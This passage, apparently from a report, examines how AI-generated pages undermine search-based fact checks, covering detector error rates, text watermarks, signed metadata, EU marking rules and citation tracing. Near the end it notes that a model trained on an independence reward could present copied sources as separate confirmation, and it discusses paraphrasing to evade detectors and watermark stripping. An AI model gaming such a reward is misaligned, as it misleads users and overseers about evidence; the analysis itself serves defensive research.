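The other filter removed repetition regardless of authorship. It calculated Self-BLEU, the measure of shared three-word sequences, for the top five documents. If the score was above 0.4, the filter dropped the document that contributed most to the overlap, added the next one from the ranking, and repeated the test. The models' answers stayed at least as accurate as before, but this filter preserved fewer human documents than the detector did.

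A repetition filter could keep a grounding check from counting near-copies as separate sources, but it only catches copied wording. Five articles that say in different words that the museum opened in 1943 would all pass the filter.

### What a 93% accurate detector leaves behind

A filter's effect depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common AI-generated pages are. Suppose a search system retrieves 1,000 pages, of which 430 are AI-generated, and the detector correctly classifies 93% of each kind. The filter removes 400 of the AI-generated pages and mistakenly removes 40 of the 570 human-written ones. Of the 560 pages left, 30 (5.4%) are AI-generated.

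A model usually reads several pages at once. If $c$ is the AI-generated share before filtering, $t$ the share of AI-generated pages that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, the share $m$ that remains is

$$m = \frac{c\,(1-t)}{c\,(1-t) + (1-c)(1-f)}$$

If $m$ is the share of remaining pages that are AI-generated, the chance that a random set of ten contains at least one such page is $1-(1-m)^{10}$. Here it is 42%, down from more than 99% without the filter.

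The 430 comes from Druck and Smith's estimate for ChatGPT's references in June 2026, which was itself made with a detector. The 93% is the off-the-shelf figure from Huang and colleagues, which covers only human text. Applying it also to AI-generated pages is an assumption, and the table shows how much depends on it.

| AI-generated pages in 1,000 | Share of them caught | Human pages wrongly flagged | AI-generated pages left | Human pages lost | Chance of at least one AI-generated page in ten |
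|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 93% | 7% | 30 | 40 | 42% |
| 430 | 80% | 7% | 86 | 40 | 78% |
| 430 | 97% | 0.01% | 13 | 0 | 20% |
| 160 | 93% | 7% | 11 | 59 | 13% |

The last row uses the 16% that the Northwestern audit found across four assistants. Because there are fewer AI-generated pages to catch, a larger share of the deleted pages are human-written, 28% compared with 9% in the first row.

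Even an imperfect filter could make a grounding check much more reliable. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 claims, where AI-generated pages repeated 90% of the model's errors, 629 true claims and 83 false ones passed the check. If the filter cuts the AI-generated share from 43% to 5.4%, 569 true claims and 19 false ones pass, and the chance that a passing claim is true rises from 0.88 to 0.97. This assumes that a human-written page on the same subject is available to replace each deleted one. For an obscure claim there may be no such page, and the checker would have to report that it found no evidence.

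### Newer detectors and newer text

The best current detectors are far more accurate than the off-the-shelf HC3 on text that is entirely human or entirely AI-generated. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. The third row of the table above uses roughly these rates. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, although the paper's main finding is that ordinary chat models can now match the company's product.

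Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories from after the detectors' training than on the older fiction. The researchers also collected 1,000 news articles published after every model in the test was released. The general-purpose models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so some of the flagged ones may be AI-generated.

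Text that is only partly AI-written is harder to detect. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2, tested on a smaller sample, did best, recognizing AI prose in 81% of cases. ProseLens, a specialized detector, managed 48%. The scores are low partly because the test counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, however light the edit. In the most lightly edited version of one dataset, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of this comparison because it ignores edits below a certain threshold. Pangram's rule seems more sensible for a grounding check, since light copyediting doesn't change where the facts came from.

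Their test has no separate category for the reverse case, an AI draft edited by a person. Such pages could be common, because people often edit a chatbot's answer before publishing it.

*PADBen* (2025) calls paraphrasing by another model the most effective way to evade detectors, and includes AI-generated text that a model has paraphrased several times. The re-indexing loop does something similar, though it isn't designed to evade detection, and by the end the fine-tuned detector missed about one rewrite in ten. A content farm that tests its pages against a detector before publishing them would presumably evade detection more often.

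A filter might also target particular models. In simulations by Druck and Smith, a single self-authored article could start a collapse, so a checker could exclude pages by its own company's models and keep the rest. In a test with stories, news articles and opinion pieces, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it was right for only 20% of texts by models from eight other developers, and it attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Anthropic. Excluding one company's pages also doesn't remove errors that models from different companies share.

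### Filtering before pages enter the index

A detector that runs at search time has to recheck pages for every query unless the operator stores its results. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, checking 80,000 passages took about five minutes, or roughly a tenth of the running time. More accurate detectors can be expensive. At the prices Desai and colleagues give, checking ten average documents from their collection would cost $3.76 with Pangram and 27 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol, which is a lot for one search.

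Yu and colleagues therefore recommend filtering pages once, before they enter the index. One of their suggestions, which they didn't build or test, is a lightweight "perplexity filter" that would flag text that reads very smoothly but attributes few of its claims to sources.

The evidence from the re-indexing loop is discouraging for the perplexity part of the filter, which relies on AI-generated text being more predictable than human text. That difference shrank as models wrote from one another's output. Perplexity is also a poor measure of accuracy. Changing a museum's opening year from 1934 to 1943 barely affects how predictable the page is, and a correct account in plain, official prose could look more suspicious than a lively account with an error.

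Filters for surface quality can let through text that makes no sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked in FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages for training language models, for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless text. It found 36 of these pages in two web crawls, and one of the 36 was in FineWeb. That page included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page out of 36 is not a bad result for the filters, and it comes from a training collection rather than a search index. But the language filter was right that the page was in English, and checking whether the text is true would take a different kind of filter.

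### What the wording can't show

Better detectors would misclassify fewer pages, but even a perfect one would remove some good evidence and keep some bad evidence. In the NAVER experiment, the merged AI-generated articles were correct more often than the original pages, so a perfect filter would have lowered the average accuracy of the documents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest checking flagged pages for factual errors, then showing the correct ones to users as optional references. But if that check relies on web search, it is a grounding check and can be circular in the same way.

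Even a filter that identified AI-written text perfectly would keep an article in which a local historian repeats a date from a chatbot. Desai and colleagues tested a similar case, using stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram correctly classified 96% of them as human prose, so a filter that relied on Pangram would keep those stories.

They also asked the models who had come up with the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI for 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so for only 30%. This might eventually help detect whole articles whose structure and arguments came from a model, but it is unlikely to help with a single fact. A story's plot and themes may resemble those of other AI-generated stories, whereas "the museum opened in 1943" reads the same whether the writer found the year in the town archive or in a chatbot's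 answer.

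## Recording where text came from: watermarks, labels and source rules

A detector guesses from the wording whether a model wrote a text. The company that runs the model can instead mark the text during generation or keep a copy, and a publisher can label its AI-generated pages. These records can be more reliable than a detector if they survive copying and the search system reads them. A search operator can also restrict its index to sources it trusts.

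### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden bias in a model's choice of words. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and co-workers published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position. The model slightly raises the probability of the green tokens, so it picks them more often than chance would predict when several words would fit, but it still picks the only word that fits even if it is red.

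Anyone with the key can recompute the splits and count the green tokens without running the model. If $G$ of a text's $T$ tokens are green, and green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Text without the watermark scores about zero on average. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the watermark raises the green share to 70%. A 200-token passage then has 140 green tokens instead of 100 and scores 5.7, which fewer than one in ten million human-written passages would reach. A 30-token sentence, about the length of many search snippets, scores only 2.2 with the same green share, and about 2% of human-written sentences of that length would score at least as high.

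SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, also biases word choice with a secret key. Sumanth Dathathri and co-workers described the method in *Nature* in 2024. The model draws a set of candidate tokens, and a keyed function gives each one random-looking scores. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament where the higher score wins each match, so the finished text has higher scores than expected by chance. In a live test with nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, so the watermark seems to do little harm to the answers. The test doesn't show how well the watermark survives after people edit and publish the answers.

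Paraphrasing weakens a watermark because it replaces many of the chosen words. If a rewrite lowers the green share in the example from 70% to 55%, a text needs 1,600 tokens instead of 100 to score 4. In a second 2023 study, Kirchenbauer and co-workers found that after people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens to recognize it, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. According to Google's documentation, thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce SynthID-Text's confidence scores.

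According to the documentation, the watermark is less effective on factual answers, which leave the model less freedom in its choice of words. This is a problem for grounding checks, which test facts. A model giving 1943 as the museum's opening year has no synonym to choose instead, so the watermark has to be in the surrounding words.

Google holds the keys for Gemini's watermark. A search engine would need a key or a detection service from every company whose text it wanted to recognize. If the companies published their keys, anyone could check a page, but a content farm could also use them to strip the watermark or forge it on a competitor's human-written page. People who run a model on their own computers can usually leave the watermark out.

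A company can instead keep a log of its model's outputs and compare suspicious pages with it. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a database of 15 million generated texts. They recognized 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts. With a log, the company could also trace the 1943 article to a particular chatbot answer, which no watermark could do. But it would have to store its users' private conversations and let outsiders search them in some form.

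### Signed metadata

C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record called a manifest to a file. The manifest lists the tool that made the file and any recorded edits. Signing software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a private key. Readers can verify the record with a public key, so the signer doesn't have to share the private one.

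A manifest recording where content came from usually accompanies a file, such as a photograph or a PDF. Copying a paragraph from a signed PDF into a web page does not copy the manifest. Invisible characters can store a record within plain text, but website software may remove them, and retyping the text always does. A missing manifest is therefore almost no evidence of who wrote a page.

A valid manifest doesn't make the content true either. Even if it correctly identified the model that wrote the museum article, the article would still give the wrong year.

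### What the EU requires for text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some of these records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text and offer a way to detect it. They can use a watermark, metadata, a log entry or another technique that works well enough.

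A separate duty covers organizations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must add a label that readers can see, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The two duties give different results for the same text:

| Text | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked can see | Yes | No |
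| An AI-generated summary of a town council decision on a newspaper's website | Yes | Yes |
| The same summary after an editor checks its facts and the newspaper takes responsibility | Yes | No |
| An AI-generated fantasy novel | Yes | No |

The reviewer must at least check the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system isn't enough, so Grok's fact-checks presumably wouldn't exempt Grokipedia from labeling. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't have to label anything. If the local historian runs her website as a hobby, the only record of the text's origin may be whatever watermark survives in the wording.

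Summaries and substantial rewrites need a mark, but grammar corrections, translations, source code and very short outputs such as single words do not. Because translations are exempt, machine translation could remove the watermark from an AI-generated article, and the translation tool wouldn't have to add a new one.

The guidelines also say that providers don't have to record a full chain of a text's origins and changes. A mark can therefore show that a model wrote the museum article but not where the model got the date.

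Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But the Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, gives systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, as the law firms Faegre Drinker (2026) and William Fry explain. Much new AI-generated text can therefore lawfully appear without a mark in October 2026, and the duty does not help with the unmarked pages already online.

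### The code of practice on marking

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission published the final version in June 2026 and later assessed it as adequate. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show that they meet them in another way.

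The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the code generally requires several layers of marking, including signed metadata and invisible watermarks, for images, audio, video and "containerised text". That term presumably means text inside a file format that can hold metadata, such as a PDF. A chatbot answer pasted into a web page is no longer in such a file.

Signatories must also provide detection tools, in most cases free of charge. Tools that recognize AI-generated content after someone has removed its marks are optional, because the code describes them as too immature to meet the Act's standards. This view is more cautious than the best recent test results suggest, but those tests used text that nobody had tried to disguise.

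Two further measures would help with copied text. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, signatories agree to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when their systems turn marked content into something new. They can also keep logs, but CEPIC, a picture industry association, notes that this is optional and requires a registry database.

### Could a search index use the marks?

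A search engine could check each page for marks when indexing it and store the result with the text. The ranker could then favor unmarked pages, or a grounding check could require at least one source without a mark. Both uses would have to treat a missing mark as "unknown", since an old AI-generated page and a human-written one may look the same.

The law doesn't require search engines to preserve the marks or let people identify them, but the European Commission encourages both. It says the marks can also help very large search engines meet their separate duties to assess risks such as disinformation. The guidelines call for detection tools that any third party can run, ideally on its own device, but a watermark that depends on a secret key is hard to check locally without handing over the key. Until shared standards exist, providers may offer their own detection services, provided these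 work with those of other companies.

Google said in 2024 that its image search would use C2PA records to tell people whether AI had created or edited a picture. No search company appears to have announced that it uses watermarks to rank or exclude text. Yu and colleagues point out that a watermark applies to a single document, while the damage in their experiment came from many synthetic documents together changing what ranked highly. Marking all 20 of their merged articles would not have returned any original page to the top ten unless the search engine also used the marks to rank or exclude text.

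### Wikipedia's rule on AI-generated articles

An operator that can't tell who wrote each page can use rules to choose its sources. Assistants cite Wikipedia heavily, and since March 2026 its English-language edition has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them for basic copyediting of their own writing and for translating articles from other Wikipedias, but they must check the results. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to quickly delete pages that show signs of unreviewed AI output, such as a leftover chatbot reply or references that don't exist.

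The rule excludes careful AI summaries along with careless ones, and it depends on editors noticing violations. It also restricts an article's wording more tightly than the origin of its claims. An editor who reads the local history page, writes a sentence in her own words and cites the page for 1943 has followed the rule. Editors would have to catch the error by applying Wikipedia's separate rules on reliable sources.

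### Source lists and date limits

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of frequently discussed sources, with ratings that range from generally reliable to deprecated. A search operator could use a similar list to block unreliable sites or to admit only reliable ones. A blocklist would miss most AI-generated pages because, as the Northwestern audit found, they are scattered over many small websites. A list of accepted sites would exclude most of those websites, but it would also exclude a small-town museum's site unless somebody had added it.

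Approved publishers can also repeat errors. The *Independent* and the *Telegraph*, which would be on many approved lists, both published the made-up name "Brazilian aardvark". Some newspapers now publish AI-generated articles without saying so, so readers can no longer tell from a site's reputation how it produced a particular page.

A stricter rule is to search only text from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The operator needs a stored copy from that time, because a website can change a page later and keep its old date. Some of this text is still AI-generated, since models such as GROVER and GPT-3 already existed, and it still contains human errors like the aardvark.

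A date limit works best for settled facts, such as the year a museum opened in the 1930s. It excludes evidence about anything that happened after the cut-off, along with later corrections to older accounts. It also removes a lot of human writing. Based on Pew's estimate for English-language pages, a cut-off would discard nearly two other pages for every one that AI generated or edited.

### Tracing ten pages to their origins

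A checker can trace each page's claim to its source instead of excluding pages. Suppose a search for the museum's opening year returns ten pages that all give 1943. The checker finds the sentence with the date on each page and follows any link, citation or attribution to an earlier source. It repeats this until it reaches a first-hand witness or record, or a page that names no source. It then merges the pages whose trails end at the same page, person or record.

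| Page | Where the date came from | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI-generated local history article that names no source | Page 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | A link to page 1 | Page 1 |
| 5 and 6 | A citation to page 3 | Page 1 |
| 7 and 8 | No citation, but nearly the same sentence as page 1 and a later date of publication | Probably page 1 |
| 9 | A travel directory that names no source | Unknown |
| 10 | A visitor's blog that credits a museum guide | The guide |

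Eight of the ten pages trace back to one AI-generated article, so there are at most three independent origins. There could be fewer, because the directory may have copied the article and the guide may have drawn on it. If the model that wrote page 1 also produced the claim being tested, that page adds almost no evidence, and at most two origins could confirm the date.

If each independent source multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 5, as in the earlier calculation, three sources would multiply the odds by only 125, while ten would multiply them by nearly ten million.

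The checker has to trace each claim separately, because the same ten pages may have taken the museum's address from its own website. Following citations is also not enough. A checker that followed Wikipedia's citation for "Brazilian aardvark" would have stopped at the *Telegraph*, although the name had appeared in Wikipedia first.

### Systems that automate part of the tracing

*SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a system that writes surveys of scientific research and automatically follows citations to their sources. The system scans each retrieved passage for citation markers and uses a language model to select those that refer to an original contribution worth tracing. It then identifies the original paper and adds its abstract to the writing model's input. This protects the survey from a later paper's distorted account, but only where the abstract covers the point. Citations are also easier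 to follow in scientific papers, which use standard formats, than on web pages, many of which cite nothing.

A newer system automates the merging step. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's "evidence root" as the origin of its support for an answer's main claim. The system runs a series of checks and stops at the first failure. It checks whether the answer has a valid citation, whether at least two cited sources support the claim, and whether those sources have at least two independent roots. Later checks test how the answer handles agreement and conflict.

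They applied it to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant by the Chinese company Tencent, all of which had passed the service's own correctness check. In 85 cases (33.2%), the answer cited several pages that didn't have two independent roots. Another 27 answers had already failed an earlier step, so 37% of the answers that reached the independence test failed it. These answers weren't necessarily wrong, and the shared roots could be press releases or official statements as easily as AI-generated articles.

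Asking a large model to make these judgments for every answer is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues trained a small one. They built 1,160 test cases from real search results, adding documents where a case needed them. Training raised the share of cases in which a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave the right overall verdict from 38.3% to 83.9%. The best untrained model in the comparison, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% but generated 6.4 times as much text per judgment. These scores cover the whole procedure, so they don't measure how accurately the small model judges independence alone.

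The researchers then used its verdicts as a reward to train a model that answers questions from fixed search results. On 512 questions, the share of answers that passed the independence test rose from 31% to 62%, according to a separate judge. Much of the gain came from better basic citation, since the number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. Among the answers that reached the independence test, the pass rate rose less, from 57% to 65%.

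Such a reward could also train a model to misrepresent its sources. When all the search results trace back to one original source, an honest answer can't pass the independence test, but the model could still earn the reward by presenting copies as separate confirmation if the judge doesn't notice. Zhao and colleagues recognize this risk and separate out the questions where it can arise.

Their judge reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, but doesn't follow links. It can merge two pages that quote the same press release. But if pages 7 and 8 in the museum example had reworded the date and page 1 were missing from the results, it would have little evidence to connect them. Combining this kind of judge with *SurveyGen-I*'s link-following would come closer to the full procedure. Yu and colleagues suggest building "provenance graphs" before pages enter the index, which might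 save each checker from repeating the work, but they haven't tested the idea.

Even a complete graph of the web would end at page 1, because the chatbot conversation behind it was private. A watermark might show that a model wrote the page, and the chatbot company's log, if it kept one, might identify the answer. If the local historian had put the date into her own words, the checker would probably have to ask her where she got it.
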